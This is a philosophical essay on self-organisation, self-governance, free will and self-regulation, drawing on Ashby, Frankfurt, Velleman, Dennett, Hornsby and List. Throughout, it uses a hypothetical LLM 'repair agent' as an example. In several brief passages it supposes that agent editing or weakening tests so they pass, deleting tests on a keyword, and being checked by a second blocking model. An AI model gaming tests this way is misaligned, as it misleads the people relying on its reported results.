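The argument refutes, at most, the claim that something organises itself with no contribution from anything else, and independence claims are rarely that strong. Ashby seems to have worried more about blurring the line between system and environment. *Putting reins on the brain. How the body and environment use it* notes that he put "self-organizing" in quotation marks and advised against using the expression. It also gives the ecological reply that an agent and its environment can reasonably be studied as a unit.

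Whether something organises itself depends on which contribution one has in mind, as one of von Foerster's own examples shows. He imagined a box of light cubes with a magnet on every face. On each cube, the three faces that meet at one corner have their north poles outwards, and the three at the opposite corner have their south poles outwards. Tiny glass pebbles fill the gaps so that the cubes can float about. When someone shakes the box, the cubes lock together into an elaborate structure. The shaking supplies energy but no plan, and von Foerster called the principle "order from noise". The cubes arrange themselves without a person (*b*) putting each one in place (*c*), but they still need a person (*b*) to decide which poles face outwards (*c*). Similarly, engineers who train a network don't set the weights one by one, but they do choose the measure of error that training reduces.

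The talk also raises a problem about boundaries. Von Foerster measured order by redundancy, R = 1 − H/H_m, where H is a system's entropy and H_m is its maximum possible entropy. R is 0 in complete disorder and 1 in perfect order. It can rise because H falls, or because H_m rises while H stays the same, which happens when a system takes in new elements and lines them up with the old ones. A bucket filling with sand would therefore count as self-organising if every new grain lined up with those already there. In a 1961 handout that Principia Cybernetica Web also quotes, Ashby counted only a fall in H as self-organisation, because H_m rises only if somebody redefines the system.

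It is harder to decide where to draw the boundary. Von Foerster remarked that he knew of no gadget that would show whether it was plugged into a self-organising region or a self-disorganising one. *Digital Ecosystems* (2009) states that whether a system organises itself depends on whether the responsible process is inside the system under consideration. The same events can therefore count as self-organisation under one boundary but not under another.

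### Measuring organisation instead

Shalizi replies to Ashby that most people who talk about self-organisation don't mean a change in a system's rule. In *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger try to make the ordinary idea exact, which is that a system becomes more organised over time without outside agents or programs ordering it.

They reject von Foerster's first step, that organisation means low entropy. Some materials at low temperature have very little entropy and no discernible organisation. Living things are never in low-entropy states, yet they are clearly organised, and rising entropy drives some kinds of biological self-organisation.

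Their alternative is statistical complexity, the least information about a system's past that someone would need in order to predict its future as well as possible. To calculate it for a system spread out in space, they pick a place and a moment and consider everything earlier that could have affected what happens there, given how fast influences travel. They treat two such pasts as equivalent if both give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next as a result. Each group of equivalent pasts is a "causal state". In symbols, if l⁻ is a past and ε(l⁻) is the causal state it belongs to, then

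C = I[ε(l⁻); l⁻],

where I is the information, in bits, that one variable carries about another. C comes to the logarithm of the effective number of causal states.

In a run of fair coin tosses, past tosses don't help predict the next one, so all pasts belong to one causal state and C is 0. C is also 0 for a string of nothing but heads, because there is only one past and it always leads to the same future. If heads and tails alternate, the predictor must know which came last, so there are two equally common causal states and C is 1 bit. C is therefore 0 for both complete disorder and complete uniformity, and it grows with the number of differences in the past that matter for predicting the future.

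Shalizi and colleagues say a system has organised if C rises between two times, and has *self*-organised if some of that rise is not due to external agents.

They tested the measure on cyclic cellular automata, which are grids of cells like Conway's Game of Life but with more colours. A cell moves on to the next colour in a cycle if at least T of its neighbours already have that colour. Each run used a 300 by 300 grid with four colours and started from random noise. With T = 1, small patches blink through the colours out of step with one another. With T = 2, rotating spirals form. T = 3 gives drifting, colliding waves, and T = 4 gives solid blocks that never change. Judging by eye, the researchers expected the spirals to be the most organised and the colliding waves to come next, but couldn't rank the other two. Averaged over 30 runs for each value of T, complexity rose from near zero to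 a plateau in all four cases. The plateau was highest for T = 2, followed by 3, 4 and 1.

The rule in each of these grids never changed, so none of them organised itself by Ashby's definition, but all of them did by the new one, to different degrees. This makes the new definition much more fruitful. The result is also good evidence that "self-organising" can have functional content, since the term groups systems with different rules by a feature that anyone can measure. However, the evidence comes from a single family of simple models, chosen partly because people already agreed what the answers should look like.

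For learned agents, the measure has a serious gap, which Shalizi and colleagues admit. Their grids received no input, so any rise in complexity had to come from inside. When a system receives structured input, and training data is highly structured, nobody has a way to tell how much of the rise is due to the input. Shalizi and colleagues suggest replacing the input with noise that has similar statistics and seeing how much the rise changes. One could try this on the repair agent by feeding it random passes and failures at the usual rate. If its behaviour grew just as complex, the complexity wouldn't be coming from the tests.

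Someone also has to choose which variables to measure. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen show how much this matters using a system with four possible states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. At first a1 and b1 have a probability of 0.1 each, and a2 and b2 have 0.4 each. Later a1 and a2 have 0.2 each, and b1 and b2 have 0.3 each. They calculate the entropy before and after this change for all four states separately and for two ways of grouping them into pairs.

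| Description of the system | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| All four states | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| {a1, a2} against {b1, b2} | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| {a1, b1} against {a2, b2} | 0.72 | 1.00 |

If order means low entropy, the same change reduces order under the first and third descriptions and slightly increases it under the second. A swarm is a less artificial example. When its scattered, motionless members begin to gather at varying speeds, their positions become more orderly but their velocities become less so.

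Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of observing systems, not a class of systems. Somebody has to decide what to record, whether the measure is entropy, as in their calculation, or statistical complexity. Two people who both record the swarm's positions must still get the same result, just as two people in the same train must agree on the speed of a passing car, so the answer isn't a matter of taste.

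### What the division leaves behind

Plato and Aristotle both answer by dividing a whole into parts, and Ashby does something similar with his coupled machines. One could take this division to show that nothing really acts on itself, since "he mastered himself" would mean that one part of him controlled another. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* meets this problem when it asks whether a system can create itself. What counts as the agent keeps shifting from one level of organisation to another, and the question becomes clearer when it is about parts acquiring organised relationships among themselves.

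Aristotle drew the other conclusion. He said that AB moves itself as a whole, although part A alone causes the motion and part B alone undergoes it. These claims are compatible. A woman walks because her muscles pull on her bones, and explaining her walking this way doesn't show that she isn't walking.

But if having the right parts is enough, almost anything counts as self-moving once the boundary is drawn widely enough. A puppet doesn't move itself, but the system made up of the puppet and the puppeteer does. Aristotle's example of ABG suggests removing every part that the motion doesn't need. An ordinary car on a motorway can keep going without its roof rack but not for long without its driver, so the smallest system that drives itself includes the driver. A self-driving car can keep going without the person in the front seat. "It drives itself" is therefore informative when the listener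 already has a boundary in mind, such as the car's bodywork, because it means that everything needed for steering is inside that boundary. The repair agent's later runs stop getting better if someone deletes either the memory file or the tests. The smallest system that improves itself therefore includes tests that employees wrote, which may surprise a customer who thought she was buying a self-improving model.

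The method doesn't always find a single smallest system. If the company keeps two copies of the memory file, either copy can be removed but not both. Aristotle noticed a related difficulty, that part of A or B might be dispensable. Still, the method finds a fact about causes, which a good description of the mechanism already contains. In both Aristotle's case and Ashby's, dividing the system explains the word, and nothing irreducible is left over.

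In Plato's case, though, one part of a man controls another whether reason controls appetite or appetite controls reason, so taking parts away won't distinguish the two. Yet Plato calls only reason's control self-mastery, because he considers reason the naturally better part. We could learn from a full account of the forces in a man's soul which part wins, but not which part's victory counts as the man's own, unless the account also explained what makes one part represent him. Plato's word "better" suggests that the missing content is normative, but it could also be some further fact about how people relate to their own desires.

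## What self-governance adds to a causal account of action

Plato left open what makes one part of a man count as the man himself. Many recent philosophers have looked for the answer in how a person's states of mind relate to one another. They usually start from a purely causal account of action and ask what it leaves out about self-governance.

### The standard account and the missing agent

The standard causal account grew out of a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. *Agency and Actions* (Hornsby 2004) discusses a version by Michael Smith, on which an action is a bodily movement caused by the agent's desire for some end and her belief that moving in this way will achieve it. The desire and the belief are also her reasons for moving. For example, a woman reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes there is some in the cup. If a muscle spasm had moved her arm along the same path, she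 would not have acted.

The desire and belief must also cause the movement "in the right way". Wallace, in *Agency*, retells Davidson's example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to survive and knows that the other man's weight endangers him. This frightens him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have given him a reason for it, but he never chose to let go. There is still no generally accepted definition of "the right way".

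If a desire and a belief are simply states with certain effects, the repair agent fits the account quite well. The instruction to keep the tests passing and a line in the prompt that traces a failure to a particular file together lead it to edit that file. Many people would deny that these are real desires and beliefs, but Velleman's 1992 objection applies even if they are.

In the standard account, a desire and a belief cause a movement, and the person seems to be only the place where this happens. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent, and Velleman described it as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, explains that Velleman relied on cases in which the account is true but the person does not fully participate in what she does. An addict wants heroin, believes his dealer has some,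 and goes to the dealer because of this desire and belief, yet he may be a helpless bystander to his own craving. A man who insults a friend may realise later that his resentment drove him to it.

Velleman thought the causal account needed further states of mind that do what we ordinarily say the agent does. He did not conclude that a person is an extra cause alongside her states of mind.

### Desires about desires

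Harry Frankfurt had already proposed one such addition. People have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. The unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants this desire not to move him to act. On Frankfurt's early view, a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to move her to act, and she is self-governed when she acts on a desire she identifies with.

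The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that, on views like this, an addict who has no objection to his addiction governs himself, even if he could not resist the drug. On these views, it also doesn't matter where his attitudes came from.

Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire has no special authority. In numbered form, the objection runs:

1. A desire does not represent a person's own point of view merely because she has it. The unwilling addict has a craving and disowns it.
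2. A second-order desire is one more desire that she has.
3. So she can disown that as well. For example, a woman may want to be free of her ambition and then decide that she only wants this because her mother despised ambitious people.
4. A third-order desire would have the same problem, and so would every later one.

Watson suggested that a person's values represent her better, because without any judgements about what is worth doing she would have no point of view. Velleman replied that people can be alienated from their values too. For example, a man may still judge that idleness is wicked but regard that judgement as a leftover from school. Frankfurt later appealed to a person's highest-order desire, whatever it is. This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain why the last desire should have more authority than the first.

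A programmer could easily give the repair agent Frankfurt's structure. The harness would send each proposed edit and the reason for it to a second model, and block any edit meant to pass a test by weakening it. The agent would then contain states about its other states, and these higher-order states would determine which of the others led to action. But we wouldn't think the second model represented the agent better than the first simply because it could block the first model's edits. If the company wrote the second model's instructions, that model might seem to represent the company.

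The same worry arises for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes someone whose education left her unable to question her attitudes, and suggests that her "programmers" govern her. Some philosophers therefore add that a self-governing person, or the process that produces her motives, must respond to a wide enough range of reasons. Others require that she be able to reason about her motives and change them. These requirements are easier to test than identification. One could show the repair agent evidence that a test is mistaken and see whether it still edits the program to pass that test. If it stops doing so, and responds to evidence in many similar cases, "self-governed" has functional content, because we can use it to predict how the agent will respond to new evidence.

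### Policies and plans

Michael Bratman's answer gives more weight to time. A person who has planned to finish a book this year doesn't decide afresh each morning whether to write. Her plan connects what she does in March with what she does in October, which makes her more than a succession of moods. As Hornsby describes Bratman's account, a person fully governs an action when it results from a policy about her own deliberation. The policy is to treat some end as a reason when she decides what to do, and to do so because of this very policy.

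Hornsby doubts that many people have such policies. A considerate man takes other people's feelings into account, but we don't suppose he has adopted a rule about which considerations should count in his deliberation, with a clause about the rule itself. If he has a policy, it is probably just to be considerate. She also doubts that a person is self-governing only when such a policy is at work. A woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper doesn't lack self-government just because no policy about deliberation made her do these things.

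The repair agent's memory file could contain a Bratman-style policy in plain English, such as "When choosing what to fix, count customer complaints as a reason, and do so because of this note." We could check the last clause by deleting the note and seeing whether complaints stopped affecting the agent's choices. If such a policy were enough for full self-government, software with a text file could have more of it than most adults. I think few people would accept this, which gives Hornsby's objection more force.

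Plans still explain a good deal of an agent's behavior. An agent that stores a half-finished plan will probably resume the work the next night, whereas an agent without one will start again from the test report. This difference is useful to know whether or not we call the first agent self-governing.

### A motive that nobody can disown

Velleman tried to end Watson's regress by asking what in a person reviews her motives. If she could step back from that too, something else would have to review it. He therefore looked for a motive that takes part in every such review, and settled on the desire to act for reasons, which he also describes as the desire to do what makes sense to oneself. Someone who rejected this desire because it made no sense would still be acting on it. When other motives compete, it strengthens the one that would lead to the action she would best understand. On this account,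 "self-governed" describes behaviour that results partly from the agent's concern to understand it.

Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, collects evidence that people have such a motive. In one experiment, researchers asked people whether they expected to vote in the next election. Far more said yes than usually vote, but turnout among those who said yes was also higher than average. Velleman takes this to show that people act to fit their own predictions. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith gave people a boring task and then had them tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 to lie came to believe the lie, but those paid $20 still thought the task was boring. Velleman suggests that $20 seemed enough to explain the lie, whereas the people paid $1 needed another explanation and decided that they had enjoyed the task.

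Velleman calls this evidence indirect, and psychologists dispute what the $1 experiment shows. People who say they will vote may also vote because they feel they have given their word. Even if everyone wants to make sense to themselves, it doesn't follow that this desire is the agent.

Speaks raises a further difficulty for Velleman, who seems to need a single desire that nobody could lose while still acting and that also helps people choose between two actions when there are reasons for both. The desire to act for *some* reason plausibly meets the first requirement, but it doesn't help with the choice because either action would satisfy it. The desire to act for the *best* reason would help, but people can lose it and still act.

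### "Self" as a way of thinking about oneself

In *Self to Self*, Velleman connects this theory with a claim about the word "self", which he thinks expresses what he calls a reflexive guise. A thought has this guise when it is about whoever is having it and represents that person as the one having it. The thought doesn't need to include the word "I". For example, a visual image shows things as they look from an unseen point, and the viewer doesn't have to identify herself to know that she is at that point.

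Velleman distinguishes three guises of the self. The first is a person's self-image, her idea of what kind of person she is. The second occurs in memory and anticipation, when she represents past and future experiences from the inside. The third occurs in self-governed action. When a person asks what caused her behaviour, part of the answer may be her capacity to understand causes, the same faculty she is using to ask the question. Velleman thinks this faculty appears to itself as "me", so when it helps to cause her behaviour, she attributes that behaviour to herself.

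An agent is self-governed in Velleman's sense only if it represents its contribution as its own. This requirement is close to the first-person reading of "self-".

Velleman argues that the "self" is a different thing in each of the three cases. Critics who accept this have replied that, even on his account, the three are more closely related than he admits. That seems right to me. Someone who wants to do what makes sense for her needs a self-image to work out what that would be. If she makes a plan, she also has to think of the person who will carry it out as herself. The repair agent's memory file helps with both, since it describes how the agent works and passes plans to later runs. We may have to decide whether Monday's run and Thursday's run are the same agent before we can decide whether the agent governs itself in Velleman's sense.

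### The robot that tells its own story

Dennett imagined a robot that narrates its life as the story of a character called Gilbert. If somebody hits the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes a blow from a bat. Dennett stipulates that the robot is "just a clanky computer" and doesn't know what it is doing. The story seems to come from a single person, but Gilbert is only a character in it, and Dennett thinks human selves have the same status. He calls a self a "center of narrative gravity". A physicist can use an object's centre of gravity to predict how it will fall, although no part of the object is its centre of gravity. Dennett also compares the brain to a termite colony, which builds mounds and sends out raiding parties although no termite has a plan for the whole.

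Velleman accepts that we make ourselves up in this way but denies that the result is fiction. His argument, which Ward (2019), in *Moving Stories*, also sets out, can be put in five steps:

1. A robot clever enough to report that it is locked in a closet could also announce that it is going into the closet, and then go in so that its story stays true.
2. Several of its routines may compete for control of its wheels. One needs fresh batteries from the supply closet, and another needs a book from the library.
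3. If neither routine is much stronger, the announcement "I'm heading for the library" tips the balance, and the robot goes to the library.
4. "I'm heading for the supply closet" would have come true as well. The part of the robot that composes the story therefore has a choice, and it picks the continuation that makes the best sense given the robot's situation and its competing routines.
5. Picking an action because it makes the best sense is deciding for reasons. So the robot governs itself, the part that composes the story is its self, and the story is true when it describes Gilbert as a unified agent.

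Velleman says that the robot has as much free will as a human being. But its announcements don't always determine what it does. If its batteries are nearly flat, it may announce a trip to the library and still end up at the closet, which Velleman treats as weakness of will.

Steps 1 to 4 describe a mechanism, and Dennett could accept all of them. They show that the narrator affects the robot's behaviour, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks the story merely accompanies it. Step 5 adds the disputed words. If we follow McDermott and rename the narrator G0500, it still chooses between destinations by checking which one fits the story. We therefore need a separate argument for calling it a self, and Velleman's is that it does what we ordinarily expect of a self.

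Ward points out that "makes the best sense" can mean two things. An action can make sense as the effect of someone's beliefs and desires, or as the next event in a story. Velleman first treated these as the same and later separated them. A student who has spent seven years on a hopeless thesis may finish it because abandoning it would leave those years without an ending. Finishing makes excellent sense as a story but may be a poor way to get what she wants from the next two years. A narrator that selects actions only for the story they make could therefore govern an agent badly.

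Language-model agents already work somewhat like Gilbert. When the repair agent's model writes "I'll fix the login fault first", the sentence becomes part of the prompt and can affect which file the agent opens next. Training also gives the model a tendency to continue a text coherently, which resembles the narrator's preference for coherence. An engineer can test how far the resemblance goes by changing the sentence to "I'll fix the billing fault first" and running the agent again. If the agent now opens the billing file, the narration guides its action, but if it still opens the login file, the narration has no effect on that choice, as Dennett supposed was true of Gilbert's. To satisfy Velleman, the agent would also have to choose its sentences because they made sense of its own behaviour, rather than because similar sentences were common in its training data.

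### Giving oneself a law

The robot in Velleman's argument writes its own part, but it doesn't bind itself to anything. Kant's autonomous will is supposed to bind itself, by the law it gives itself. Many readers have found this paradoxical:

1. If someone makes a law for herself, she makes it either for a reason or for no reason.
2. If she has a reason, then it already had authority over her, and she didn't create that authority by making the law.
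3. If she has no reason, the law is arbitrary. She can repeal it whenever she likes, so it doesn't bind her.
4. So nobody can bind herself merely by making a law.

Velleman compares the related idea of self-creation to a rabbit pulling himself out of a hat. Defenders of that idea often point to the way a people can write itself a constitution. Velleman observes that the citizens exist before the state, but no smaller persons exist who could meet and set up a person.

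The repair agent faces a practical version of the problem if it writes "Never edit the tests" in its memory file. If a later run can delete the note, the rule lasts only as long as each run keeps following it. If the harness makes the note permanent, then the harness, which the company wrote, enforces the rule.

Kant's defenders can reject the first step. On Velleman's reading, the self that governs is a person's rational nature, which she shares with every other person. She doesn't choose the law, because acting rationally consists in following it. The law comes from her in the sense that she is a rational being. This removes the paradox, but it leaves the governing self with none of the traits that distinguish one person from another. This reading also makes Kant's claim harder to apply to software. We can find out which rule an agent follows and what would make it stop, but Kant makes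 the normative claim that the law has authority over rational beings, whatever they actually do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia article bases a more modest kind of authority on the fact that nobody else can initiate a person's actions. To act, she has to treat her own decision as settling what she will do, even if she decides to obey someone else. Software lacks this protection because an operator can insert a sentence into the prompt where the model's own plan would go, and nothing in the repair agent's loop marks it as coming from outside.

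### Against looking for the agent inside

The standard account treats an action as an event caused by other events and states. Hornsby argues that this leaves out the person who acts, and that Frankfurt, Bratman and Velleman can't fix the omission by adding more states.

People often do something without any event occurring that counts as their doing it. A woman who wants to eat less sees a box of chocolates and deliberately doesn't take one. Her desire and belief explain what she did, but they didn't cause a bodily movement, because there wasn't one. Similarly, the repair agent may leave a failing test alone because of a note that the test server is down. The note explains why the agent left the test alone, even though the log contains no such act.

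Hornsby also denies that explanations of action explain why an event occurred. When we ask why someone spoiled the show, we want to know about her. "For revenge on the producer" is an equally good answer whether she drugged the leading actor or failed to turn up.

Hornsby's third reason comes from David Hume, who concluded from anatomy that we have no power to move our limbs, only a power to move tiny things in our nerves that eventually move them. Hornsby thinks this conclusion is absurd and that it results from looking for an agent inside the skull. On her view, agents are whole human beings, and they cause the results of their actions. A driver who brakes causes the car to stop. The driver doesn't also need to cause the braking.

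In *Agency and Alienation* (2004), Hornsby applies this to raising an arm. A person raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it and, in doing so, exercises her capacity to raise it, so that it goes up because she tried. If a neuroscientist notices her trying and lifts the arm by remote control, the person hasn't exercised that capacity. Hornsby admits that the account is circular, since it uses the idea of being able to raise one's arm, but she isn't trying to define action in terms that leave people out.

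Part of Hornsby's argument also applies to software. It would be odd to search the repair agent's parameters for a small component that is the real agent when the whole configuration reads, edits and tests. But Hornsby can take for granted what a whole person is, because each of us has a body and others can see where it ends. Somebody has to decide where the repair agent ends, and her account doesn't help with that decision.

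Agent-causalists such as Richard Taylor go further. Taylor holds that when I act, I am the cause, and that I am not identical with any event or state usually offered as the real cause. Wallace reports Helen Steward's related view that agents settle what their bodies do, and that attempts to analyse this settling in terms of events are circular. Himmelreich's *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem* mentions Steward's more recent suggestion that the agent sustains an action while it is going on.

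If an agent is a cause that we can't reduce to states and events, "self-governed" has irreducible content. Two systems could then share every state and event even though only one contained an agent. That would make it hard to decide whether the repair agent, or even a neighbour, is such an agent. Wallace agrees that common sense counts people as causes of what they do, but he finds it "incredible (if flattering)" that we should be among the basic ingredients of reality. It is hard to see what evidence could show that we are.

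### If the parts suffice, the agent does no work

Himmelreich argues that the disappearing agent is a case of a more general puzzle about causes at different levels. The argument can be stated like this:

1. A woman's desire for the cup, together with other states of her mind, causes the cup to end up in her hand.
2. She is distinct from those states and belongs to a different level of description.
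3. If two distinct things belong to different levels, they do not both cause the same result.
4. So she does not cause the cup to end up in her hand.

Step 3 is the exclusion principle. Philosophers of mind know it from an argument that nerve impulses leave desires no causal role in action. One could argue in the same way that the multiplications leave the repair agent's plan no causal role, and that the plan leaves the agent none.

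Taylor in effect reverses the argument, starting from the claim that the woman causes the result and concluding that her states of mind do not. Frankfurt, Watson and Velleman can be read as rejecting step 2, since they identify the agent with a privileged group of her states. Some causal theorists accept the conclusion.

The principle itself is open to doubt. People usually defend it by saying it would be strange if every action had two sufficient causes, like a man who is always shot by two marksmen at once. Karen Bennett argues that this overlooks how a desire is related to the nerve impulses. The desire depends on them, whereas the two marksmen are independent of each other. Similarly, if a crowd blocks a road, it is no coincidence that the people in the crowd also block it.

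A ballet isn't identical to its dancers, but it isn't a separate thing that happens alongside their movements. Wallace thinks an agent stands in a similar relation to certain causal processes in a person's mind, provided that they connect with the rest of her psychology. His example of a process that fails this condition is the urge of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder to check the gas stove. The urge grows out of his concern for his family, and he may even approve of checking. But he would check whether or not he approved, so the process is insensitive to much of what he thinks and wants. Wallace calls this a failure of agential constitution.

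An engineer could look for the same failure in software. If the repair agent deletes a test whenever the word "deprecated" appears in the log, regardless of its instruction, its notes and the other results, that behaviour is cut off from the rest of the system, much as the urge is. Wallace's account is a sketch, and he doesn't say exactly how much sensitivity is enough. But on his account, whether an action is self-governed depends on how widely it responds to the agent's other states, and a good enough description of the mechanism would include that information.

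### Whether a higher-level cause can make the difference

Christian List and Peter Menzies offered a different reply, which keeps the exclusion principle and uses it to favour the higher level. They take a cause to be something that makes a difference. F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

1. In every relevantly similar situation in which F is present, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent, G is absent.

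The repair agent's plan to fix the login fault may have caused it to open the login file. The plan is written in the prompt in particular words, but other words could have expressed the same plan.

| Situation | Plan | Words in the prompt | Does it open the login file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Fix login first | "I'll fix login first" | Yes |
| Similar | Fix login first | "Login is the place to start" | Yes |
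| Similar | Fix billing first | "I'll fix billing first" | No |

The plan meets both conditions. The exact words meet condition 1 but fail condition 2, because the agent still opens the file in the second row, where they are absent. So the plan makes the difference, not the exact words. List and Menzies showed that when a higher-level cause still produces its effect after small changes in how it is realised, it excludes the lower-level state as a cause.

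Whether an agent's plan causes its behaviour is an empirical question. If a trivial rewording of the prompt sent the agent to a different file, the wording rather than the plan would make the difference. An experimenter can check this by rewording the prompt a few hundred times. The reply therefore supports treating plans, goals and desires as causes only where behaviour is stable under such rewording, and the same test helps show when talk of an agent's plan has functional content.

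Many people will also reject its implication that those exact words weren't a cause of what the computer did next, since the computer plainly processed them. One could answer that there are two kinds of cause. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, for example, distinguish the state that produces the effect from the higher-level state that ensures some such state will be present.

Himmelreich tries to extend the reply from states of mind to the agent herself, but I think this extension has a problem. In the third row of the table, the repair agent is present but doesn't open the login file. If F stands for the agent as a whole, condition 1 fails. Himmelreich lets F stand for the agent at the time of acting, and he treats that agent as a bundle of properties that includes her mental states. But if the bundle has to include the plan to fix login, it is the plan that distinguishes the first two rows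 from the third. If the bundle can leave out the plan, condition 1 fails again.

The agent is a better explanation than its plan when we ask a different question, why there are any new patches at all on Tuesday morning. There would have been some whichever plan the repair agent had, and none without the agent, so the agent makes the difference here rather than its particular plan. "The agent did it" and "its plan did it" can both be true because they answer different questions. A description of the mechanism detailed enough for us to work out what would happen in each situation already contains both answers, so the agent's causal role can be real without being irreducible.

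### List's test for free will in AI

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) turns this way of thinking about levels into a test for machines. List argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does, rather than look for a mysterious property, an indeterministic algorithm or unpredictable behaviour. List's 2024 version was stricter, asking whether regarding the system that way was explanatorily *indispensable*. The repair agent might fail the 2024 test and pass the 2025 one, because an engineer with enough time could calculate its outputs without mentioning goals but would rarely have a good reason to.

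The condition about alternatives looks hard for a deterministic program to meet. In Horgan's *Free Will Is Real*, List says that we have no evidence for determinism in psychology, and that we can think about people in two ways, one of them as heaps of interacting particles. We can also describe the repair agent at two levels. Given the exact prompt, the parameters and the state of the random-number generator, only one next step is possible. If we know only that three tests are failing and that its goal is to make them all pass, several next steps are consistent with what we know, and it may take different ones on different nights.

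Any vague description leaves several futures open. If we describe a roulette wheel only as spinning, for example, it has many possible outcomes. List therefore needs his other conditions to exclude the wheel, since we gain nothing by attributing goals to it. He also needs the higher-level description to be the one that best explains the agent's choices, not just the one that omits the most information. If it is, "free" has functional content at that level, but it doesn't mean that the repair agent could have acted differently with exactly the same inputs and internal state.

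According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents built on language models and concluded that they met all three conditions for free will: goal-directed agency, genuine choice and control over their actions. This isn't very surprising when the conditions are functional, because developers build such agents to pursue goals by selecting among possible actions. Someone who thinks the conclusion is absurd will probably dispute the conditions rather than what the agents did.

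*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 reply to List, accepts his conditions as necessary for strong free will but sufficient only for "functional autonomy". On its account, strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. This ability requires consciousness and emotions such as resentment, which current AI systems lack.

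The requirement about goals is separable from the requirement about consciousness. The repair agent fails the requirement about goals because it can't replace the instruction to keep the tests passing. A company could change that by letting it rewrite the instruction, and could then observe which goals it chose and what evidence led it to choose them. Observing the new instruction wouldn't be enough to show that these choices expressed the agent's values, because that also depends on Watson's question about which of its states represent the agent. The claim that such revision also requires consciousness needs its own argument. The reply to List treats moral responsibility as a further, third level, so even an agent with strong free will would not automatically be to blame for what it did.

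## Self-regulation and self-maintenance in machines and organisms

People call a heating system with a thermostat self-regulating, even though the thermostat can't turn its own dial, just as the repair agent can't replace the instruction the company gave it. Suppose someone sets the dial to 20°C, and a switch turns the boiler on when the room falls below 19°C and off when it rises above 21°C. If someone opens a window, the room cools, the boiler runs longer, and the temperature comes back up. Engineers call this negative feedback because the system responds to a deviation with a change in the opposite direction.

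"Self-regulating" says more than "has a feedback loop". Take a unit that can both heat and cool, and let e be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm. At each step, the unit removes k times the deviation:

e′ = e − ke = (1 − k)e.

If k is 0.5, a deviation of 4 degrees shrinks to 2 and then to 1. If an electrician has crossed the wires, k might be −0.5, and the deviation grows from 4 to 6 to 9. If k is 2.5, the unit corrects in the right direction but by far too much, so 4 becomes −6 and then 9. All three units have a feedback loop, but only the first regulates the temperature. In this formula, the deviation dies away only if k is between 0 and 2.

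Someone who knows k can work this out, so for her, calling the unit "self-regulating" adds no facts about it. The word still has functional content, because it also applies to sweating and to the governor on a steam engine, and in each case we can use it to predict recovery after a disturbance. But it doesn't specify who chose the target, which in the heating system was the person at the dial.

### Ashby's second loop

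Regulation fails if k is wrong and nobody corrects it. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a nervous system copes with this problem. In his example, a train driver closes the throttle by bending his elbow, but if he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. No connection between a red light and a muscle is therefore correct in itself, and the brain has to find connections that work together. Ashby wanted to know what sort of machine could do that without a designer specifying each connection.

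Ashby built the homeostat in the 1940s. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, it changed its own structure in steps whenever a critical variable left its limits, and settled only when its behavior kept the variable within them. In a lecture, Di Paolo (2006) calls this double feedback. The first loop connects the system to its surroundings, and the second changes the settings of the first.

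To work this way, the heating and cooling unit needs only a second device that picks a new k at random from a list whenever the room is more than 12 degrees from the target. Suppose the unit starts with crossed wires.

| Step | Deviation e | What the second device does | k for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Nothing | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | Nothing | −0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | Nothing | −0.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | Picks a new k | 2.5 |
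| 4 | −20.25 | Picks a new k | 0.5 |
| 5 | −10.1 | Nothing | 0.5 |
| 6 | −5.1 | Nothing | 0.5 |

The second device keeps changing k while things are going badly and stops when they aren't, without ever calculating which k is right. Ashby compared this to natural selection, because an unstable arrangement destroys itself and a stable one remains. The device may fail, because its list might contain no value between 0 and 2.

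Nobody chose 0.5, so this unit regulates itself in a stronger sense than the thermostat does, because it works without a person (*b*) getting the wiring right (*c*). Calling it self-regulating in this sense also supports a new prediction, that it will probably recover if someone crosses its wires again. But somebody chose the list and the 12-degree limit. The second loop follows a fixed rule, so Ashby's later argument that no machine changes its own organisation applies to it too.

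The repair agent's notes form a similar second loop around its editing and testing. But the agent writes a note after every run, while the homeostat changed only when something had gone wrong. The company set the target for both of the agent's loops.

### How much of its next state a system determines

One way to separate self-regulation from outside control is to measure how much each contributes. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, made what they called a "tentative proposal" for such a measure. It asks how much a system's present state helps to predict its next state, for someone who already knows what the environment has been doing. If Sₙ is the system's state at step n and Eₙ is the environment's, the measure is

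Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ).

I again stands for information in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". The number m sets how far back the record of the environment goes. Aₘ also equals the uncertainty about the next state given the environment, minus the uncertainty that remains once the present state is known too. In a deterministic machine no uncertainty remains, so Aₘ equals the first quantity.

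Three devices each hold one bit, 0 or 1. A coin toss sets the starting state, and a new toss supplies the input at every step. Here m = 0, so only the current input counts as known.

- The copier's next state is its input. Anyone who knows the input knows the next state, so no uncertainty is left for the present state to remove, and A₀ = 0.
- The flipper changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0 whatever the input. Knowing the input doesn't help, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the next state. The present state removes it all, so A₀ = 1.
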